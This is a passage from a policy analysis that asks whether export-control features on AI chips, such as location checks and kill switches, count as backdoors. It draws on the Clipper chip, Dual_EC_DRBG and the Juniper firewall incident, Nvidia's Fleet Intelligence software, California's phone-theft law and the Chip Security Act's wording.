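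None of this would stop officials from checking chips more often or sharing the results with another agency. Those changes happen on the servers, so the limits would have to come from law. A statute could list the data a check may collect, restrict its use to export enforcement, set a deadline for deleting it, and forbid any function that stops or slows a chip. It could also require a new vote in Congress before officials added to the list of data.

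Laws can change while the systems they govern stay in place. After Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission adopted security safeguards for telephone companies. It later rolled them back, and in September 2026 two senators proposed a voluntary framework, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The networks held the same kinds of records throughout.

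An expiry date in the statute would help only if the statute also required manufacturers to remove the code. Otherwise the location check could remain after the requirement expired, just as export-grade encryption remained in software for 15 years after the Commerce Department relaxed the rules, with few people paying attention to it.

### The case for purpose, and what attackers do with it

Purpose matters for legitimacy. A public law comes from an elected legislature, and journalists, courts and voters can examine it. The owner of a chip that fails a check can find out which agency is responsible and challenge the result, whereas someone whose phone a spy has tapped usually doesn't know there is anything to challenge. It would be odd to treat the check and the tap as morally equal just because the owner chose neither.

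A lawful purpose also restrains most of the people who have access. An engineer at a chip company asked to trace a journalist's computer could point out that the law covers only smuggling. Written limits and a log of every request would let an inspector catch colleagues who ignored those limits. Spinellis noted that the security researcher Steven Bellovin drew a similar lesson from Athens, that logging and process matter. Spinellis and Prevelakis had found both badly lacking there.

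An attacker who gains access to a feature built for a lawful purpose can still misuse it. A chip's signature check confirms that the right key was used, but not whether the person using it had a court order, had stolen a password or was acting on a grudge. Accountability also tends to come after the harm is done. Greek regulators could fine Vodafone once the taps came to light, but the ministers' conversations had already been intercepted.

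A lawful purpose also doesn't guarantee that officials will disclose weaknesses. Gallagher reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA kept the study from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security before Salt Typhoon. His claim is hard to prove, but outsiders cannot hold anyone accountable for a risk they don't know about.

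A lawful purpose can therefore help justify a feature without making it safer. It also doesn't determine whether the feature is a backdoor, since none of the main definitions exempts lawful features. The older federal definition comes closest, because it describes a backdoor as "typically unauthorized", but "typically" means that some backdoors may be authorized. Zdziarski would still call an update service a backdoor if a government controlled it by secret court order.

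## Do disclosure and consent change the answer?

Under several definitions, a feature stops being a backdoor once the chip's owners know about it or agree to it. Disclosure and consent don't make the feature harder for a thief to use. Two cases from cryptography show the difference disclosure makes. The US government announced the Clipper chip in 1993, while the suspected weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, lay in unexplained constants in a published standard.

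### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a "voluntary program" to secure telephone calls while leaving them open to police wiretaps. The program used key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of a key that can unlock users' messages. The White House later said officials had decided to disclose the technology because it gave access to those keys.

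The cryptographer Matt Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time. His *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) explains how the system was supposed to work.

1. Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two escrow agencies each held one share of the unit key, and nobody could reconstruct it without both.
2. When two people started a call, their devices agreed on a session key to encrypt it.
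3. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. It held the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting invalid fields (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.
4. Police who tapped the line recorded the call and the access field. They opened the field with the family key and took the serial number to the escrow agencies.
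5. The agencies supplied their shares of the unit key. The police combined them, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

A user who wanted privacy from the police had a reason to leave out the access field or send a fake one, so the chips would not decrypt a call until they had received a valid field. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the encrypted session key was genuine.

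Blaze found in 1994 that this was easy to defeat. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ possible values, so about one in 65,536 random 128-bit strings passes. A user could keep submitting random strings to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string with the call. The other chip would accept it too, and the call would have the full protection of the government's cipher, but the police would find nothing useful in the field.

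The flaw Blaze found in Clipper was in its enforcement. A technically skilled criminal could escape the wiretap, while ordinary users still had to trust the government to guard a database of everyone's keys. The flaw did not let anyone listen to an honest user's calls, a point Nvidia blurs when it cites Clipper against kill switches and writes that the flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. NIST (1994) replied to Blaze that the system still met its basic design objective and that its use was "strictly voluntary".

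Disclosure helped Blaze find the flaw. The NSA, which had designed the system, gave him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. But the agency kept the cipher, the family key and the checksum method secret, so he had to work out the rules by sending the card altered fields and seeing which ones it rejected.

The program was also less voluntary than it sounded. Nobody had to buy a Clipper device, but the government worked to remove the alternatives. In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone encryption device that used an ordinary cipher with no government key. Officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T then recalled the original models. The export rules on strong encryption also came to favour Clipper, because the White House (1994) announced procedures for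 exporting Clipper products to most countries.

Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system, which the government had abandoned by 1998. Blaze calls the access a "back door" even though everyone knew about it, but it doesn't meet the definition in NIST's glossary, which requires a backdoor to be undocumented.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of several approved ways to generate random numbers. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. The standard listed both points without showing how Q was chosen.

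In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained why that mattered. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and each step works roughly like this:

output = the x-coordinate of *s*Q, with 16 bits removed

next secret number = the x-coordinate of *s*P

Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Then:

*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P

An eavesdropper with *d* could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each resulting point by *d*. One of the results would give the generator's next secret number, and the eavesdropper could identify the right one by checking the candidates against a little more output. From then on, the eavesdropper could predict everything the generator produced. Anyone else would first have to calculate *d* from P and Q, which is far beyond existing computers.

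Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had *d*. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken the standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. There is strong suspicion that the NSA has *d*, but nobody has publicly proved it.

Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in firewalls that companies and governments bought to protect their connections. After the 2013 reports, Juniper told customers that its version was safe because it replaced the standard's Q with its own and passed the output through a second generator, which would hide the numbers an eavesdropper needed.

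In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues analysed the software and reported in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. A programming error kept the second generator from running, so the firewalls sent out raw Dual_EC output. If the intruder chose the new Q so that they would know the matching *d*, as seems likely, they could decrypt traffic passing through the affected firewalls.

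Juniper's software already used a constant whose value could expose all the traffic, so the intruder only had to change it and did not have to design a backdoor. The altered software kept working normally for customers, and Juniper did not discover the change for three years.

### What secrecy adds

If a manufacturer keeps a feature secret, owners can't protect themselves by refusing it, watching for its use, or asking who holds the key. Secrecy is also evidence of bad faith, since a manufacturer with an innocent reason for a feature can usually explain it.

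But disclosing the feature doesn't make it less powerful. If NIST had announced that the NSA held *d*, the mathematics would have worked just as well for the NSA or anyone who stole the number. The announcement would have protected people only by persuading them to use something else. Similarly, the government announced Clipper's escrow database, but the database would still have been worth stealing.

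Juniper's case also shows that partial disclosure can be of little use. The possible weakness had been public for five years when the intruder changed the constant, and Juniper's later assurance relied on a safeguard that did not run. A chip manufacturer could make the same kind of mistake in good faith. For example, its manual might say that a location check can only sign a number, when a firmware flaw lets it do more.

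### Four levels of transparency

"Disclosed" can mean at least four things. Outsiders may know that a feature exists, know how it works, know when someone uses it, or be able to verify any of this for themselves.

| What outsiders could know | Clipper | Dual_EC_DRBG in Juniper's firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Yes, from the announcement | The general weakness from 2007, but the altered constant only from 2015 |
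| How it works | In outline, with the cipher and checksum method secret | The algorithm in full, but not the origin of the constants |
| When someone uses it | Not the person under surveillance | No, because an eavesdropper can decrypt traffic without touching the firewall |
| Whether the claims are true | Partly, by experimenting on a chip | Yes, by taking the software apart, but nobody published the flaw until after Juniper's announcement |

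A manufacturer can easily reveal that a feature exists. Explaining how it works is harder, particularly if the explanation would also help people evade it. But Blaze's experience suggests that hiding the details doesn't prevent evasion for long, since he needed only the chip's normal interface to find a workaround.

A location check doesn't have to be secret, unlike a wiretap, which must stay hidden from its target while it is running. A smuggler who learns that a server has just pinged a chip in Shenzhen can't do much about the result. Designers could therefore let owners log every check, and a manufacturer would need a good reason to refuse.

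Verification is the most demanding level. If a manufacturer published the source code of its location check, the code would show only what the manufacturer says it installed. To verify that claim, an outside laboratory would need to confirm that this code produced the exact firmware running on the chips and that no other firmware could use the same key.

### A kill switch that the owner controls

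In 2014, when phone theft was widespread, California passed SB 962, which required smartphones to have a remote-disable feature to make stolen phones worthless. Few people called it a backdoor, mainly because the phone's owner controlled it.

The law covers smartphones made from 1 July 2015 and sold in California. Each phone must have a function that lets its authorised user disable calls, texts, web browsing and apps if someone else has it. The authorised user must be able to reverse the lock, but a factory reset must not remove it. During setup, the phone must prompt the user to turn the function on, but the user can opt out at any time. The law doesn't require the phone to block emergency calls. A shop that knowingly sells phones without the function can face a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

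Lawmakers also considered that officials might want to use the switch. A government agency that asks to cut off a phone's service with it must follow an existing California law that generally requires a court order.

There is fairly good evidence that such locks deter thieves. Apple added a similar lock to the iPhone in September 2013. Over the next year, iPhone thefts fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half, officials in the three cities reported in February 2015. The officials had campaigned for the locks, and other things may have reduced theft over the same period. The falls also came before the California law took effect, so they are better evidence about Apple's lock than about the legal requirement.

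California required manufacturers to include an anti-theft lock in phones but let owners opt out. That approach would be hard to use for export control. A phone's owner is normally the victim of the theft and wants the lock to work, but the owner of a diverted AI chip may be the smuggler, who would opt out.

Resale also limits consent. Someone who buys a second-hand phone can get a device that someone else controls if the previous owner never removed the lock. AI chips are resold too, and a chip's second owner may never have seen the terms the first one accepted.

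### Nvidia's criterion and its own software

In August 2025, Nvidia distinguished optional, user-controlled software from a hardwired kill switch, and rejected a comparison between a kill switch and phone functions like "find my phone". Nvidia says responsible software works "with the user's knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software it announced four months later, is a good test of that standard.

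#### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent gathers data about the machine and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items:

- identifying details, including each GPU's serial number, the server's name, and its public and private network addresses;
- the versions of the operating system, the drivers and the GPU's firmware;
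- the server's processors, memory, disks and network connections;
- temperature, power consumption, faults and clock speeds;
- how busy each part of the GPU is and how much data it exchanges with other chips.

The items do not include the customer's files or model weights, but the activity records are detailed and reveal much more than a timed location check would. They show, for example, what share of its time a GPU spends on the half-precision arithmetic common in AI work. Someone with these figures for a whole data centre could probably tell when a large training run began and ended, and roughly how many chips it used.

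The list has no separate entry for location. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), an Nvidia official told Reuters that estimating location from message timing would be about as accurate as other internet services can manage. The public network address would be another clue to location.

The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that the customer creates these zones and assigns machines to them, so a zone labelled "Kuala Lumpur" does not prove that its machines are there. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting.

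#### How much of it outsiders can check

Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. A customer can also run the agent in an offline mode that writes the data to local files. An owner can therefore check what the agent sends, which a Clipper user could not do.

Nvidia's promise of open code covers the agent but not the cloud service that receives the data. An owner can confirm that the agent sent a serial number but can't check what Nvidia's servers do with it, how long they keep any copies, or who else sees them. Publishing the agent's code also doesn't make the GPU's firmware any easier to inspect.

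Open code also creates a problem for export enforcement, because a dishonest owner can change the agent to report false information. Attestation makes this harder, but Fleet Intelligence offers it only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but without attestation. A smuggler with H100s could presumably edit the agent so that servers in Malaysia reported the serial numbers of chips that were really in China.

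#### Whether it can control a chip

Nvidia says the agent only reads data and makes no changes to the server. It told Reuters that its own servers cannot write anything back to the chip and that the software has no feature for remotely controlling a registered system. The service can recommend a repair when it detects a fault, but the customer has to carry it out.

Outsiders can test most of this by reading the agent's code and watching its network traffic. Nvidia also told Reuters that no feature in its GPUs allows anyone to disable them remotely. This much broader claim may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it from the agent's code, because it is about the chip and its firmware.

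In December 2025, Fleet Intelligence easily met Nvidia's criterion. Nvidia described it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed" in its announcement, and a customer that disliked the terms could ignore it. It would have been hard to call the software a backdoor under any of the main definitions.

### From an option to a condition of sale

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The partner programme in Southeast Asia was the first reported case in which refusing the software had a commercial cost. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

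The 30 November requirement, which covers overseas AI cloud companies ("neoclouds"), went further. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how the Commerce Department's audits would verify location.

None of these accounts describes a change to the agent. It could be the same program, collecting the same data and still unable to control a chip. But its purpose and the consequences of refusing it had changed. Nvidia had presented it as a maintenance tool that helped customers find overheating servers, and now wanted some of them to use it to satisfy American export officials.

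For those neoclouds, the software isn't optional, so it no longer meets the first part of Nvidia's criterion. It is less clear whether the user still controls it. A neocloud runs the server, so it can presumably stop the agent, but it might then lose its supply of chips.

That doesn't make Fleet Intelligence a backdoor. Nvidia said that optional, user-controlled software is not a backdoor, which doesn't imply that all compulsory software is one. The company has also announced the requirement, published the agent's code and given the neoclouds a chance to read both. But Nvidia can't keep answering foreign customers' suspicions by calling the software optional. It would have to rely on the narrower claim that the agent can only report data.

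### Does consent count if it comes with the chip?

Businesses accept conditions of sale all the time. A neocloud has lawyers, knows that American export rules apply to the chips, and can read the agent's code before signing. If it buys on those terms, it would be strange to say that Nvidia has monitored it secretly or against its will. Buyers who object can choose another supplier, which would give Nvidia a reason to change the terms.

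The argument is weaker for companies that already depend on Nvidia. A neocloud may have borrowed heavily to buy thousands of Nvidia GPUs and promised customers years of access to them. Switching suppliers would mean replacing hardware and adapting software. If Nvidia makes the tool a condition of the next delivery, the company can refuse only by risking the rest of its business. Similarly, the Clipper program stayed voluntary, but AT&T's customers lost the alternative.

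It also matters whether the monitoring requirement is introduced before or after the sale. Suppose a company in Thailand buys 1,000 GPUs in 2025 with no monitoring requirement, and in 2027 Nvidia makes enrolment a condition of further sales. The company may agree to enrol the new chips. If it must also enrol the old ones, Nvidia is using the new sale to change the terms of the earlier sale. Nvidia has not said whether its requirement will apply to chips it has already sold.

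Consent given as a condition of sale should count if the seller discloses the condition before purchase, explains what the feature does and who receives the data, and asks again before adding anything. It counts for much less if the buyer has no realistic alternative or the seller can change the terms later. Even the best terms would fail Zdziarski's stricter test, which requires that owners be able to withdraw consent. An export-control feature can hardly allow that, because any smuggler would withdraw it.

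### When the owner rents the chips out

Neoclouds rent most of their computing power to other companies, sometimes in other countries. Suppose a drug company in Jakarta rents 512 GPUs from a Malaysian neocloud for six weeks to train a model of how proteins fold. The neocloud has agreed to run Fleet Intelligence, which the drug company may never have heard of.

Fleet Intelligence could show Nvidia that 512 GPUs suddenly became very busy, exchanged large amounts of data for six weeks and then went idle. It would not show the proteins or the model. If the neocloud included the customer's name in its server names, the record might also reveal who was renting them. That would interest a competitor, and it might interest an official who wanted to know who was training models in Southeast Asia.

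The neocloud can agree to disclose where its own chips are, but it has less right to agree, on a tenant's behalf, to disclose what the tenant is doing. Fleet Intelligence reports both together. Nvidia could separate them by offering an audit mode that sent only each chip's identity, its attestation and the timing of its reply. The neocloud could keep the activity data on its own computers, as the agent's offline mode already allows, but Nvidia hasn't said whether that would satisfy the new requirement.

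A neocloud that manages the server can run the agent without the tenant noticing. But a tenant that rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system would probably have to install the agent or let the neocloud do it. That tenant could at least read the code first, since Nvidia offers the software to cloud tenants as well as owners. In either case, the neocloud could disclose in the rental contract what the agent collects and who receives it.

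The tenant has even more at stake with a remote-disable feature. If the chips stopped, the neocloud would lose rent, but the tenant could lose its training run and might have no right to appeal to whoever issued the licence. An owner that accepts an operating licence therefore accepts a risk for people who may not know the licence exists. For them, even a fully documented switch could be a backdoor by Thomas and Francillon's test.

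## What does the Chip Security Act require, and does it forbid a kill switch?

The latest public version of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate some way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted. It would not order the department to require a kill switch, but it does not clearly forbid one.

That text is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Gungor and Guldogan, *US House passes defense authorization bill*, 2026). Negotiators have since been merging it with the Senate's bill, but had not released the result as of 4 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported "minimal changes" to the Act but did not say which earlier version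 had been changed, so the final law may differ from the June wording.

### From a tracker in every chip to a choice of methods

As Senator Cotton introduced it, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required every covered chip to have location verification before export. The June amendment accepts several methods, some of which require no change to the chip.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
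|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Chips must have location verification before export | Chips must be "secured by" a mechanism that can reliably verify whether they have been diverted |
| Deadline for Commerce | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification through software, firmware, hardware or physical means | On-site audits, company attestations, ping-based checks, or other methods that Commerce accepts |
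| Products | AI chips and computers in listed export categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Later mechanisms | Commerce must study them, including ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must study them, but may decide whether to require any |
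| Record of locations and users | Optional | Optional, with wider powers to demand information |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require one |

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 already had the one-year deadline and the choice of methods. The June text makes two further concessions, judging by the passages Rehman quotes from the committee's version. It says the final rule "may" include a duty to report chips that a mechanism could not account for, which the March version made mandatory. It also requires reliable verification only as far as is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department will write, rather than "to the maximum extent practicable". If the department recommended only audits, it could argue that the law required nothing more.

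If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the department would have until late July 2027 to send Congress its recommendations, until late September to propose regulations, and until the end of the year to make them final, though it could move faster. The regulations would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law, so a circuit that nobody had developed by then would not qualify.

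### Which chips the Act would reach

The requirement would apply when someone exports a covered product, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover chips in the United States, graphics cards for games, ordinary central processors, or chips that mainly route network traffic. Companies that design covered chips, such as Nvidia, would have to comply, but companies that only manufacture them, such as TSMC, would not. The chips must not reach countries under an American arms embargo, including China, or any others the Secretary of Commerce adds.

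According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said its aim was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The amendment covers far fewer chips and doesn't require anyone to tag them.

Whether a chip needs a security mechanism also depends on when it was sold. Suppose a company in Thailand bought GPUs in 2025 and still runs them in 2028. Nobody has exported or transferred them since the Act took effect, so the company would not need to add a mechanism. If it sold them to another Thai company, the requirement would apply to the sale. But a separate clause lets the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of any covered product "that has been exported", no matter how long ago.

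### An audit is not part of the chip

The June amendment keeps the committee's loose definition of a "chip security mechanism", under which the mechanism does not have to involve the inside of a chip.

In an audit, an inspector might visit a data centre in Malaysia that is supposed to hold 2,000 chips and check their serial numbers against the export records. The chips would need no new code and would not have to respond to any message. The owner might find the visit intrusive, but it would be odd to call it a backdoor, since it gives nobody a way into the computers.

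A company attestation also requires no change to the chip. In the amendment, an attestation is a company's periodic confirmation that it can account for all its chips, not the signed statement that a chip produces about itself. An American company, its subsidiary, or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable could give one. American companies and their subsidiaries would have to certify that they kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad.

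Of the methods the amendment names, only the ping-based check needs the chip to respond. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the March version, leaves room for the other methods by describing exporters adding security mechanisms to the AI chip "supply chain". FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), published the day before the committee vote to urge members to support the bill, said that it would require chip manufacturers to implement "technical security measures", but that description does not fit well with an inspector checking a list of serial numbers.

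Nvidia could therefore comply without changing its chips, if the Commerce Department let it. But the department would probably want location checks as well, for practical reasons. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would add work for about ten full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million up to 2031. It listed their tasks as writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Ten people could not also count chips around the world, so companies or outside auditors would presumably have to do it.

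Audits also have to be hard to prepare for. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move incriminating equipment, and wants random or short-notice inspections instead. The definition allows the Commerce Department to require such inspections but doesn't oblige it to.

The department could also choose different methods for different places and companies. It might accept a yearly attestation from an American cloud company in Japan and demand weekly pings from a new distributor in Malaysia. So whether the Act puts a new feature in exported chips may vary by place and company.

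### "Construed to direct the Secretary to"

The kill-switch clause is a rule of construction, a provision on how officials and judges should interpret the rest of a law. It says that nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", and it lists a kill switch and a geofence as examples. The same rule covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

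The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reads this clause as a ban. Its fact sheet responds to the charge that the Act requires "a security backdoor, kill switch, or spyware" by stating that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". It then quotes the part of the clause about functionality, after saying that the Act may not be construed "as requiring" such mechanisms. Even that wording does not establish a ban, because a law that does not require something may still allow it.

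Suppose a school's homework policy says, "Nothing in this policy directs teachers to set homework on Fridays." A teacher who sets Friday homework has not broken the policy, because that sentence doesn't forbid it.

On the narrower reading of the clause, Congress would only be declining to order a kill switch. This reading fits the rest of the amendment. The Secretary "shall" act for the mechanisms due in the first year, and the clause stops anyone from claiming that this order includes a kill switch. For mechanisms added later, the Secretary "may" act, which is a power rather than an order, so a clause about what the section directs might not limit it. Adding "or authorize" after "direct" would close most of this gap.

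#### The case for reading it as a ban

The rest of the list gives CAIS Action some support. The same opening phrase also introduces the items about companies that only fabricate chips and about chips inside the United States. If "direct" only means "order", the Secretary could impose the Act's requirements on TSMC or on a data centre in Texas. The drafters probably meant these items to be real limits, so the item on kill switches could be one too.

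Another item suggests that the drafters chose the opening phrase without much care. Read literally with that phrase, it provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to "limit any other enforcement authority" of the Secretary. The drafters presumably meant that the section does not reduce the government's other powers. A judge who noticed this might be reluctant to rely heavily on the exact word "direct".

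But even if CAIS Action is right that the clause bans the Secretary from requiring a kill switch under this section, the clause also preserves the department's other powers, including those under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If any of those powers already let the department require a kill switch, the Chip Security Act would leave them intact.

It may also be hard to get a court to decide between the readings. The amendment adopts the administrative procedures of the 2018 law, which exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

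#### Which reading is better

The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better, though the broad one is probably what most supporters intend. The Act does not require a kill switch, but saying that it "explicitly forbids" one is too strong. The difference matters to a foreign buyer who wants to know what American officials could do in 2030, as well as what Congress has told them to do now.

The clause would still offer some political protection. A Secretary who used the Act to demand a kill switch would have to explain to Congress why the department was requiring something Congress had given as an example of what it was not ordering. That protection depends on who is in office.

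CAIS Action's claim that the Act "prohibits these vulnerabilities" is wrong for another reason. The clause concerns what the Secretary may be taken to require and doesn't restrict manufacturers, so Nvidia could choose to add a kill switch without breaking the Act. The clause also doesn't mention backdoors or spyware. Whether it covers a particular backdoor would depend on whether the backdoor hindered the chip or meaningfully undermined its cybersecurity.

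The amendment does not define "kill switch", "geofencing" or "meaningfully". The phrase "may hinder" is broad enough to cover an operating licence or a cap that slows the chip down, whatever the designer calls it. "Meaningfully" is less helpful to owners, because it allows some loss of security and leaves the department to judge how much.

### No compulsory change to the hardware

Under another item in the list, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". This addresses the industry's worry that it would have to redesign its products.

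The item has both a benefit and a drawback for security. It would not add a new circuit that owners could neither inspect nor remove, but it also would not require anyone to build the small fixed circuit that would be hardest to expand later.

The item also applies only to location checks. A hardware operating licence like the one Petrie designed is not a location check, so only the clause on kill switches would protect against it. The definition of a chip security mechanism still includes "hardware-enabled" mechanisms.

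### The second stage

The worry about kill switches began with the second stage of the 2025 U.S. Senate bill. The Commerce Department would have had to study additional mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. One purpose of these mechanisms was to achieve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate. The department would then have had to require any mechanisms it found suitable.

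The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’s Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took the reference to modified functionality to mean "performance degradation or a kill switch". That was a fair reading, because it is hard to think of another way to modify a smuggled chip that would help enforce an export control.

The June amendment removes both methods from the list and drops the open-ended purpose. It calls the later mechanisms "enhanced" instead of "secondary", and their stated purposes are mostly complying with export law, detecting diversion and identifying smuggling intermediaries. The department would make its first assessment within two years and repeat it annually for three more years. If the Act were signed at the end of 2026, the assessments would run from 2028 to 2031. The department has up to two years after an assessment to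 impose a requirement, so it might not require the last new mechanism until 2033.

A phrase kept from the Senate bill requires the department to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of the chips. A geofence would prevent such use, while a location check only detects it.

The choice between the two readings would matter if, in 2029, the department found that location checks were working well but smuggled chips were still running in China. An official might then propose firmware that stops a chip after 30 days without a successful check. If the kill-switch clause is a ban, the department could not require that firmware. If the clause means only that the Act itself does not require a kill switch, the official could argue that the department "may" require the firmware once it has assessed the costs.

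The assessment would have to consider how the method affects the chip's performance, whether it could introduce new vulnerabilities, and how easily someone could tamper with it. In developing the requirements, the Secretary must also "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". This duty is stronger than the one in the Senate bill, which gave priority only to confidentiality. However, "prioritize" does not set a level of risk that would rule out a mechanism.

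This duty applies only to the second stage. For the mechanisms due in the first year, the department must consult experts in cybersecurity and privacy and use their comments to align the mechanisms with "best practices". Its initial assessment must analyse costs and recommend methods that are effective and technically feasible, but need not analyse new vulnerabilities. A location check required in 2027 could therefore receive less formal security review than an improvement to it in 2029, even though the first version would add the new code to the chips.

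### A government list of chips and users

The amendment would allow the Commerce Department to keep a central record of covered products, including each one's location and current end-user. CAIS Action expects the department to leave this information with companies instead.

The Senate bill would let the department demand the information from companies that hold an export licence or other authorisation. The House amendment extends this to anyone involved in a covered product's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer, if the product is going abroad. That could include a security contractor at a foreign data centre. The Congressional Budget Office treated the duty on companies without licences as a new federal mandate, though it expected them to have the information readily available.

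The section sets no deadline for deleting old entries and no limit on how often the department may update them. It applies a confidentiality provision from the 2018 export law, which gives the information some protection from public disclosure but would not help much against a thief who broke into the database.

The text also does not define "end-user". When a neocloud rents its chips to a drug company, the end-user could be the neocloud, which runs them, or the drug company, which decides what they compute. A record that listed renters as end-users would change with every rental and show American officials who was using AI chips in much of the world.

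Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. That may be a worthwhile use, but the Act would establish the record for a different purpose. Unless the statute limits how the record can be used, a later government could use it that way, or in a less attractive way, without asking the owners of the listed chips.

### What Commerce decides, and what owners are told

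The amendment leaves the design choices that matter most to the backdoor question to the department. It describes a ping-based check as using "a trusted landmark server" and secure software or firmware. That could mean a program that the owner starts and can watch, which is hard to call a backdoor. It could also mean firmware that answers the server automatically, whatever the owner prefers, which is much closer to one. The amendment also does not settle who runs the servers or how long they keep the results.

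The department could also waive the Act's requirements altogether. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers have not dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient supply of foreign chips not covered by the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

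The text gives an honest owner one useful protection. If the department requires reports of failed checks, it must first allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A company in Singapore that failed a check because of a slow connection could show that its chips were still there before anyone reported them to BIS. The text does not give the company a right to see the report or to appeal.

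The amendment does not require anyone to tell owners what a mechanism does, when it runs or what it records. But the department must publish proposed regulations, ask for comments on how companies should share information securely, and explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. Its reports to Congress must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. A buyer who followed this process would therefore know that a location check existed and roughly how it worked.

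Publishing rules does not by itself notify the people affected, and the rules can leave out details an owner would need to check the feature. The department could require full documentation and logs, or it could approve a mechanism that only the manufacturer understood. A neocloud's tenants are in an even weaker position because the amendment does not mention them.

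## How does existing American and European law treat such features?

None of the main American or European laws that bear on AI chips bans backdoors by name. Under these laws, a feature's legality depends on narrower questions, such as who authorised the access, what the seller told the owner, and how well the product resists attack. A disclosed location check is therefore probably lawful in both places. The legality of a remote-disable feature is less clear. BIS may already be able to require one as a condition of an export licence, but the feature would conflict with European duties that apply in full from December 2027.

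### The wiretap law does not reach chips

In the United States, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, requires telephone companies and other telecommunications carriers to build government access into their systems. They must be able to isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authority.

CALEA "does not authorize any law enforcement agency or officer" to require a specific design from a carrier or an equipment manufacturer, or to prohibit a feature. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. When police have permission only to record which numbers a phone calls, the carrier must not give them information that reveals the subscriber's location, beyond what the phone number shows.

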